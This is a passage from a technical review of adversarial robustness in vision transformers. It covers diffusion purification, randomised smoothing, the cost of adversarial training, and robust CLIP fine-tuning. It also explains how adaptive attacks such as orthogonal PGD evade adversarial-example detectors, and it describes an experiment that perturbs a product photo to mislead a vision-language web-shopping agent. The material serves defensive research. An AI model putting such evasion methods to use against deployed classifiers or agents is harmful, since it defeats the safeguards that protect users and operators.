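A static attack hardly affects DiffPure. When Nie and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 and then purified the images, accuracy was 67.01%, compared with a clean accuracy of 67.79%. Their adaptive attack lowered accuracy to 40.93%.

One weakness of that adaptive attack is that it used an estimated gradient, because an exact gradient through 150 denoising steps needs a great deal of memory. The team used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that such defences appeared less robust when the attack used better gradient estimates, and *NADD* (2026) also notes that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy.

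Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for one classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) later estimated about 46.84%, using PGD with EOT and full gradients. *ADBM* shows a similar drop, from a reported 71.29% to 51.13% under an improved attack, and then to 45.83% with the complete gradient.

These results change how two of Nie and colleagues' own experiments can be interpreted. The first used Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, to check for gradient masking. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 85.42% under Square, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack, so they concluded that masking wasn't a problem. But the check showed only that attacking with their gradients worked better than attacking without any.

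The second experiment removed the randomness from the denoising steps, which lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But some of the difference may have arisen because the attack was too weak to test a random defence properly, since the stronger attacks lowered the random version's robust accuracy to roughly 46%.

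A thorough attack on a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the standard test, PGD with EOT, averaging over 20 random runs at each PGD step. It uses 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. With 150 denoising steps per run, even the 20-step attack would need 60,000 forward passes through the diffusion network for each image.

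*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful two-day attack on a diffusion purifier, run on two A100 GPUs. At 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1%, or 19.9% after allowing for images that the classifier got wrong anyway. The computation required may deter some attackers, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are rare.

### Newer tests on transformers

Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about the drawbacks of purifying images for transformers than about the robustness it provides. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) applied DiffPure's procedure to ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Purification lowered clean accuracy by 5.60% for ViT-B/16, 6.79% for Swin-B and 8.62% for ResNet-50.

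The attacks targeted pixels, magnitudes and phases, following Kim and colleagues, and the reported benefits were larger for the two transformers than for the CNN. This result is encouraging because JPEG and smoothing do little against the low-frequency distortion of phase attacks. But the attacks had no fixed budget, and their loss function included only the classifier, so the benefits apply only to static attackers, which don't adapt to the defense.

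Lin and colleagues tested purifiers that alter images before they reach an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images with a ViT. Standard purifiers shrink their input to 256 × 256 pixels. On photographs containing text, one purifier lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points when it shrank the images this way. The drop was only 4.0 points when the purifier processed the full-resolution image in tiles and the agent's answer was decided by a vote over 20 purified copies.

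In a simulated web shop, an attacker who didn't know about the defence changed one product photo by up to 64/255. The tiled diffusion purifier kept 85.0% accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. Among the JPEG, rounding and noise settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, the best kept 40.0% under attack. Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Diffusion can therefore remove large, visible perturbations that simple filters leave behind, at least when the attacker doesn't anticipate it.

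Running time is now less of an obstacle. Using four network evaluations, Lin and colleagues' purifier took 1.05 seconds per run on a web page, compared with 45.57 seconds for a 200-step version. *DBLP* (2025), which distills the denoising process into a faster model, reports 0.2 seconds per image.

Recent adaptive tests of standard classifiers focus on CNNs. The best result in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) is 36.87% L∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet. For DeiT-S, the 43.18% from Nie and colleagues is still a useful reference, but it comes from the adjoint method and is probably too high.

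### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a strong enough attack with a proof. The defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + n) = c), with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below

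R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a lower bound on the top class's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25, the top class gets at least 90% of the vote and the runner-up gets at most 10%, then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. With bounds of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones. But the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

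An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, which makes the vote close and the radius small. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) therefore uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. It matches the diffusion time to the noise level by solving σ² = (1 − α)/α, then denoises in a single step. This was more accurate than running the full sequence of steps, probably because each extra step adds noise and detail that was not in the original image.

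Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 and for BEiT-Large, a larger vision transformer. The last column shows how far every pixel value could move at once within that radius:

| Model and dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value |
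|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-Large, ImageNet | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0.33 pixel steps |
| BEiT-Large, ImageNet | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 0.66 pixel steps |
| BEiT-Large, ImageNet | 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 1.3 pixel steps |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 1.2 pixel steps |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 63.0% | 2.3 pixel steps |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 77.0% | 32.1% | 4.6 pixel steps |

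These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the usual L∞ budgets allow. An attack that moves every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 has an L2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the radius at which BEiT-Large reached 71.1%. Larger radii need more noise, which also lowers clean accuracy. Without the defence, BEiT-Large had 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 had 97.9% on CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy can also mislead unless it is reported with clean accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Such a classifier can certify every image of its chosen class at any radius.

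Computing a certificate is slow because the model must classify many noisy copies of each image. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10. At their reported speed of 825 copies per second on an A100, certifying one small image takes about two minutes. They used 10,000 copies on ImageNet, where the models are much larger. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of sampling as impractical for large vision-language models. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports that certification is almost ten times faster.

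## What does adversarial training achieve, and what does it cost?

An adversarially trained ViT needs no filter in front of it and no detector beside it, because the defence is in the weights. The training objective contains the attacker's problem:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation δᵢ within the budget for image i. The outer minimum finds weights θ that keep the average loss low even on those perturbed images. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used a typical training step on CIFAR-10:

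1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels and hold the weights fixed.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. Every step runs the model forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient for each pixel.
3. Run the model on the attacked images and calculate the gradient for the weights.
4. Update the weights and discard the perturbations.

The attack starts again the next time an image comes up, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work.

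An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass. An adversarial update with k attack steps takes k + 1 of each, so ten-step training takes about 11 times as much computation. This is an overestimate, because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. If computing those gradients is a third of the work in an ordinary update, the ratio is 1 + 2k/3, or about 7.7 for ten steps.

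### Why ViTs needed their own recipes

Mo and colleagues tested which parts of the usual ViT training recipe still worked under attack. They trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

- **Pre-training:** Starting from a model trained normally on ImageNet raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Without it, ViT-B reached only about 30% even on attacked versions of its own training images. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K gave no further gain.
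- **Gradient clipping:** This caps the size of each weight gradient. Without it, gradients exploded early in training and ViT-B ended at 10% on both datasets, which is chance. With it, robust accuracy was 48.33% on CIFAR-10 and 64.20% on Imagenette. Swin-B trained without clipping but did slightly worse.
- **Augmentation:** Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training images, helped ViT-B on CIFAR-10. RandAugment, which applies random distortions, hurt.
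- **Optimiser:** Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave ViT-B 49.06% on CIFAR-10, against 46.76% for the best AdamW run. AdamW is the usual choice for ViTs.
- **Longer training:** Doubling the number of epochs didn't help.

The augmentation result fits other evidence that combining attacks with heavy distortions can make training images too hard to fit. In the *RobustART* benchmark (Tang and colleagues, 2021), ViT-B/16 had trouble fitting attacked images when its usual augmentations were also applied. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal used only light augmentation for XCiT, a transformer whose attention mixes feature channels instead of patches.

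Some of these rules depend on the amount of data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. Longer training now helped, with ViT-B/2's robust accuracy rising from 71.31% at 2,000 epochs to 72.52% at 6,000. SGD reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, compared with 94.35% for the Lion optimiser. But the SGD run used a learning rate from a recipe for convolutional networks, so it doesn't show that SGD can't work.

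A standard ViT turns each patch into a vector with a single linear map, while a convolutional stem uses a few convolution layers instead. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that this small architectural change, together with changes to the training scheme, significantly affected robustness.

The stem's contribution is harder to isolate by comparing papers. A ViT-B with the stem has 54.66% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, while Mo and colleagues' ViT-B has 34.40%. But another team's plain ViT-B/16 reached 53.5%, so most of the 20-point gap between the first two seems to come from better training.

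### Starting with weaker attacks

Mo and colleagues also designed two warm-ups that weaken the attack early in training. Attention random dropping blocks part of the attacker's gradient. A block's output depends on its input both through attention and through the residual connection, and the gradient has a term for each:

∂L/∂zₗ₋₁ = ∂L/∂zₗ · ∂f/∂z′ₗ · (uₗ · ∂A/∂zₗ₋₁ + 1)

A is the attention part of block l, f is the rest of the block, and z′ₗ is the value passed between them. Ordinary backpropagation has uₗ = 1. The warm-up sets uₗ to 0 with probability p, so the gradient flows only through the residual path, while the forward pass stays the same. Perturbation random masking erases the perturbation on a random share of the patches before each attack step. Both p and the masked share fall steadily from 1 to 0 over the first few epochs, and then training continues against the full attack.

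These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Model | No warm-up | Gradient dropping | Patch masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06% | 49.65% | 50.01% | 50.03% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.62% | 45.45% | 45.68% | 45.99% |
| Swin-B | 46.89% | 44.38% | 47.25% | 47.50% |
| ConViT-B | 34.21% | 49.16% | 49.28% | 49.33% |

All three sizes of ConViT, a ViT that starts out with convolution-like attention, gained 15 to 18 points with both warm-ups. But their clean accuracy without a warm-up was only 53% to 62%, so ordinary adversarial training had largely failed on them. The other seven models gained 0.6 to 2.4 points. Mo and colleagues chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each model and method, which could account for some of these smaller gains.

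The warm-ups probably help mainly by preventing training from failing early. The main experiments don't include a simpler alternative, such as starting with a small perturbation budget, so it is unclear whether the benefit has anything to do with attention or patches.

### Cutting the cost of training

Using fewer attack steps saves the most computation, but training against a weak attack can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist a one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Debenedetti and colleagues' largest XCiT had 43.78% robust accuracy on ImageNet after one-step training, and 47.60% after they switched to two steps.

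ViTs allow another reduction in computation because they can process an image with some of its patches missing. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that dropping random patches achieved this and also made one-step training more stable. It also found that using attention to choose which patches to drop gave a better balance between speed and robustness.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvXL, a method that does most of its training on small images with one or two attack steps, then finishes with a short period on full-size images with three steps. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels cut that stage's computation by three quarters. Clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three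 quarters of the patches instead reduced computation by the same amount but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%.

The short second stage was essential. Without it, the model trained on 112-pixel images had 39.3% robust accuracy.

These savings made it possible to train on far more data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with PGD at 4/255 and computation relative to the first row:

| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
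|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3× | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11× | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 3× | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16× | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 18× | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 77× | 83.3% | 68.2% |

LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned images from the web. With ImageNet-1K alone, moving from ViT-L to the much larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. The two ViT-L rows with equal computation show that more data helped even without more training.

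More data also helped transformers more than CNNs. At the Base size on ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored 54.2% and ViT scored 52.5%. At the Large size with LAION-400M, ViT scored 62.2% and ConvNeXt scored 58.5%. The near-tie that Bai and colleagues found between matched small models therefore doesn't show which architecture is better at scale.

### The highest robust accuracies

RobustBench is no longer a reliable guide to the best results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, noted in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. The tables published by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, put a Swin-L first on ImageNet with 59.68% and a WideResNet, a type of CNN, first on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%. Both figures are lower than results published elsewhere. The budgets below are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the robust accuracies are from AutoAttack:

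| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013 million | ImageNet-1K and DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 197 million | ImageNet-1K | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 87 million | ImageNet-1K | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |
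| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 85 million | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | Over 302 million | CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Since the leaderboard has fallen behind, newer models could have beaten either of the top ViTs without appearing on it.

On CIFAR-10, the ViT's lead is small. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs, and after 2,000 its robust accuracy was only 72.17%. In their best comparison, both architectures trained for 2,000 epochs on the same 50 million synthetic images. ViT-B/2 reached 71.31%, against 70.69% for a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. The optimiser doesn't seem to explain the gap, because switching a smaller WideResNet to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.11 points.

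The ranking also depends on how hard people have attacked each model. MeanSparse, which edits the internal features of an already robust model, has 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's paper but 73.10% in RobustBench's tables. On ImageNet, the figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. A likely reason is that RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved, while Bunzel uses only AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack alone, the MeanSparse CNN would rank slightly ahead of ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-10.

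Even the best models remain easy to fool on many images. AutoAttack made ViT-g/14 misclassify about 15% of the ImageNet images it had classified correctly, and made ViT-L/2 misclassify about 22% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

The simplest way to measure the loss in clean accuracy is to train the same model with and without adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for three sizes of XCiT on ImageNet. The ordinarily trained models reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained versions in RobustBench have 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%. The loss is 8 to 9 percentage points, or about a tenth of the original accuracy.

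Bunzel found similar losses when he compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because most of its comparisons use a related architecture. With exact matches only, the gap was 14.0 points. The ImageNet gap rises to 17.9 points when the robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, but that figure also reflects differences in size, design and data.

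More data can raise both clean and robust accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 on real CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Their ViT-L/2 has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet in RobustBench (94.78%).

This doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy. An ordinary ViT-L/2 trained on the same synthetic images might be even more accurate, but the paper doesn't report one. AdvXL's 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet likewise needs to be compared with that of a ViT-g/14 trained on the same data without attacks, which is also missing.

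Developers can also adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with TRADES, a training loss that adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between a clean image and its attacked version. Raising the penalty's weight, β, should increase robustness and lower clean accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with TRADES, raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.09 points. Raising β above 3 lowered both.

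Another approach combines a robust classifier with a more accurate ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. Compared with the top Swin-L there, it gains 2.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy, but it requires running two large models.

With a very small perturbation budget, adversarial training may not reduce clean accuracy. In *RobustART*, a mild form of adversarial training at 0.5/255, an eighth of the budget used for the ImageNet results above, raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of CNNs.

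### Who can afford it

AdvXL's ViT-g/14 took about 6.3 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations to train, roughly 12 times as many as the previous best model. Training entirely on full-size images with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as many operations as AdvXL used. According to the AdvXL paper, training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute even when the images are small. Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-L/2 processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images a second on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the 10,000-epoch run took about 43 hours on that cluster.

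Adversarial training does all of its computation before deployment, so a robust ViT classifies an image as fast as an ordinary ViT of the same size. Diffusion purification, by contrast, adds computation for every image. Adversarial training therefore suits systems that handle many images, provided that someone has already trained a suitable model.

### Attacks the model didn't train on

The training objective covers only one set of perturbations. AdvXL and several other models trained on L∞ attacks also faced AutoAttack with two other distances:

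| Model | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same model, 320-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to an image's pixel values. A budget of 75 lets an attacker change 75 pixel values across their full range and leave the other 150,000 or so unchanged. Training only on faint, widespread perturbations does little to prepare a model for this kind of attack, and its robust accuracy falls sharply.

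Scale also helped against attacks the models had not trained for. ViT-g/14 is most fairly compared with the ConvNeXt-L tested on larger images, because AdvXL also finished training on larger, 336-pixel images. ViT-g/14's robust accuracy was 14.2 points higher against L2 attacks and 12.9 points higher against L1, slightly more than its 11.6-point lead against the L∞ attack both models had trained for. But its robust accuracy was still about a third lower against L1 than against L∞.

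Patch attacks lie much further outside the set of perturbations used in training. Changing one 16 × 16 patch without limit can move 768 pixel values across their full range, giving an L1 distance of up to 768 and an L2 distance of up to 27.7, which are 10 and 14 times the budgets in the table. None of these robust accuracies measures robustness to such a patch.

RobustBench tests ImageNet models at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and no higher, so its ranking doesn't show how steeply robust accuracy falls at larger budgets.

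Adversarial training can make a model less robust to fog. In RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. But fog is an unfavourable test for adversarially trained models. Across a wide range of corruptions, one strong L∞-trained model averaged 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary model.

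The obvious remedy is to train on several threats. For each image, the trainer would attack in every allowed way and use the perturbation with the highest loss:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_t max_{δ ∈ S_t(xᵢ)} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here S_t(xᵢ) contains the perturbations that threat t allows for image i. With three threats and three attack steps for each, every update takes about ten forward and backward passes, instead of four for a single threat. The leading ViTs weren't trained on several threats at once. AdvXL trained only on L∞ attacks, and Wu, Song and colleagues trained separate models for L∞ and L2.

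### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images

Training CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most defenders fine-tune its image encoder. They try to make CLIP robust while keeping its ability to recognise classes that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Fu and Zhang describe several ways to do this.

TeCoA applies the usual adversarial objective, with CLIP's text vectors in place of a classification head. It moves each attacked image closer to the text for its correct class. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original CLIP, to keep more of what CLIP already knew. FARE uses no labels. It trains the new encoder f_θ to give an attacked image the same vector that the original encoder f₀ gave the clean one:

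min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖²

Averaged over the nine datasets in Fu and Zhang's comparison, with ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD at 1/255, the results are:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.6% | 2.4% |
| FARE | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| TeCoA | 33.9% | 21.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.0% | 23.2% |

FARE loses half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA but is less robust. PMG-AFT has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA and is more robust. All three lose far more clean accuracy than the XCiT models did, even though the budget here is only a quarter as large. The loss varies widely between datasets. With TeCoA, clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 30.0% on food photographs, but only from 85.7% to 71.7% on general objects. Fine-tuning on a narrower range of images than CLIP was originally trained on may explain part of this.

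Ten PGD steps are also a weak test compared with AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

Some defenders leave the encoder unchanged and train only the text prompt, which takes less compute. Others use attacked images from the start of pre-training. Similarly, AdvXL trains a new image encoder on attacked web images against a fixed CLIP text encoder. Its high clean accuracy on ImageNet suggests that training for robustness from the start may reduce clean accuracy less than adding it afterwards, but it hasn't been tested on the same nine datasets.

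### What fine-tuning changes inside a ViT

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the internal changes behind such gains. Despite its title, the study trained models on blurred and noisy images and used no attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

In one experiment, separate copies of a ViT-B/16 were each fine-tuned on 10,000 ImageNet images with one type and strength of corruption, then tested on 1,000 new images. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy or clean images. Training on noise likewise did not improve accuracy on blurred images. Less protection carried over between blur and noise than between L∞ and L1 attacks, where there was some transfer.

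Gao and colleagues applied the final classification head to the CLS vector after every block to see when the model's prediction settled. The correct class ranked first at an earlier block in the fine-tuned models than in the original, especially for blurred images. The models trained on the strongest corruption showed their advantage in the middle and later blocks.

The team also measured the spread of attention by the entropy of each token's attention weights, which is high when a token attends evenly to the whole image. In the original model, corruption made attention more concentrated in the early blocks and more spread out in the later ones. Fine-tuning on blur reduced the later spread, so the model seemed to focus on particular patches again. Fine-tuning on noise had a smaller effect, mostly between the second and fifth blocks.

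The features near the end of the network showed no such change. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, on the output of the second-to-last block. They compared each image's features with those of its blurred version. The similarities had almost the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned models, even though the fine-tuned model classified more of the blurred images correctly.

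Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain may not depend on fundamentally different representations. But their comparison can't rule out new features, because two models can learn different features and still show the same similarity between clean and blurred images. Brief fine-tuning on 10,000 images may also be too little to change what a ViT represents, whereas AdvXL trained its largest models on more than five billion samples.

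## Do the detectors hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

Most published detection scores come from static attacks, which target the classifier and ignore the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an image x′ that meets three conditions at once:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ τ

Here f(x′) is the predicted label, y is the correct one, s is the suspicion score and τ is the detector's threshold. A static attack meets the last condition only by chance. A high TPR against it shows that one way of fooling the classifier leaves a trace, but not that every successful attack within the budget must leave one.

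### Why adding the two losses can fail

The obvious adaptive attack combines both goals in one sum, with a weight λ on the suspicion score:

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · s(x′)

This can fail even when a suitable image exists. Suppose that an attacker can reach only three images, that the classifier errs once its loss passes 1, and that the detector flags scores above 2:

| Image | Classifier's loss | Suspicion score | Fools the classifier | Passes the detector |
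|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Mild change | 2 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong change | 10 | 5 | Yes | No |

Only the mild change succeeds, but no value of λ gives it the highest sum. The sum is highest for the strong change, which the detector flags, when λ is below 1.98, and for the unchanged image when λ is above 1.98. A researcher who tried a hundred values of λ would see the attack fail every time and might attribute the failures to the detector.

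The remedy is to stop rewarding progress on a goal that the attack has already met:

maximise min(L, 1) − λ · max(s − 2, 0)

The mild change now scores 1, the unchanged image 0.1 and the strong change 1 − 3λ, so the mild change has the highest score for any positive λ.

Attacks that follow gradients have two more problems. If one goal's gradient is thousands of times larger than the other's, the attack effectively optimizes only that goal. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step towards one goal undoes progress on the other.

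### Orthogonal PGD

Orthogonal PGD, which Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021, deals with both problems by working on one goal at a time. Let g_f be the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_s the gradient of the suspicion score. While the classifier is still right, the attack steps along

g_f − (g_f · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

The attack first steps along g_f, the gradient of the classifier's loss, with its component along g_s, the gradient of the suspicion score, removed. A small step in this direction raises the classifier's loss and, to first order, leaves the suspicion score unchanged. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack instead lowers the suspicion score, using only the part of g_s that doesn't affect the classifier's loss. As in ordinary PGD, it projects the image back into the budget after every step.

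In two dimensions, suppose g_f is (1, 1) and g_s is (1, 0). A step along g_f would raise both the loss and the suspicion score. Removing the component along g_s leaves (0, 1), which raises the loss but not the suspicion score, so the attack needs no weight λ. The attack must step along the projected direction itself, because taking the sign of each entry, as ordinary L∞ PGD does, can bring back some of the component along g_s.

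The formula also shows that a detector can withstand the attack only if its gradient lines up with the classifier's, so that every change that fools the classifier also makes the detector more likely to flag the image. A detector can separate ordinary attacks from clean images perfectly without having this property.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They began with their own CW attack, which ignored the detector, and then adapted it to each detector that it hadn't already beaten. The datasets were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. "Distortion" below is the average L2 distance between the original and attacked images:

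| Detector | Static CW attack | Adaptive CW attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Caught 98% on MNIST | 100% success, distortion 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers | Caught 81% at 28% FPR on CIFAR-10 | Evaded, distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, found no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
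| Classifier given only the main components | – | Easier to fool than an undefended CNN |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% at 37% FPR on MNIST | – |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Missed a set of 100 attacked images | – |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, distortion 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Uncertainty under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distortion 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST |
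| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks on MNIST | Evaded with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against the static attack. The detector on inner layers is the most similar to Protego, since both train a network on a classifier's activations. It caught 99% of examples from two simpler attacks, one of them FGSM. Against CW, it caught fewer and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean images.

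Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density score than its original, so it looked more typical of clean images. The principal-component detector succeeded on MNIST because the border pixels in that dataset are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them.

For detectors with a network of their own, Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into a single classifier with one extra class. If Z(x)ᵢ is the logit for class i and D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image, then

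G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

As long as the largest class logit is positive, G predicts the extra class exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary targeted attack on G therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The multiplication keeps the detector's term on the same scale as the class logits.

The same merged-model attack failed at first against dropout uncertainty, which still caught 60% of the attacks. The uncertainty score depends on class probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant in the attack's loss balanced fooling the classifier with evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the merged model and sampled several copies of the network, each with different units switched off. They looked for an image that all the copies assigned to the target class. This attack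 succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector, so the earlier 60% detection rate reflected the weakness of the first attack.

Dropout still made attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, they needed about five times as much distortion, although people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break.

### Imitating clean images

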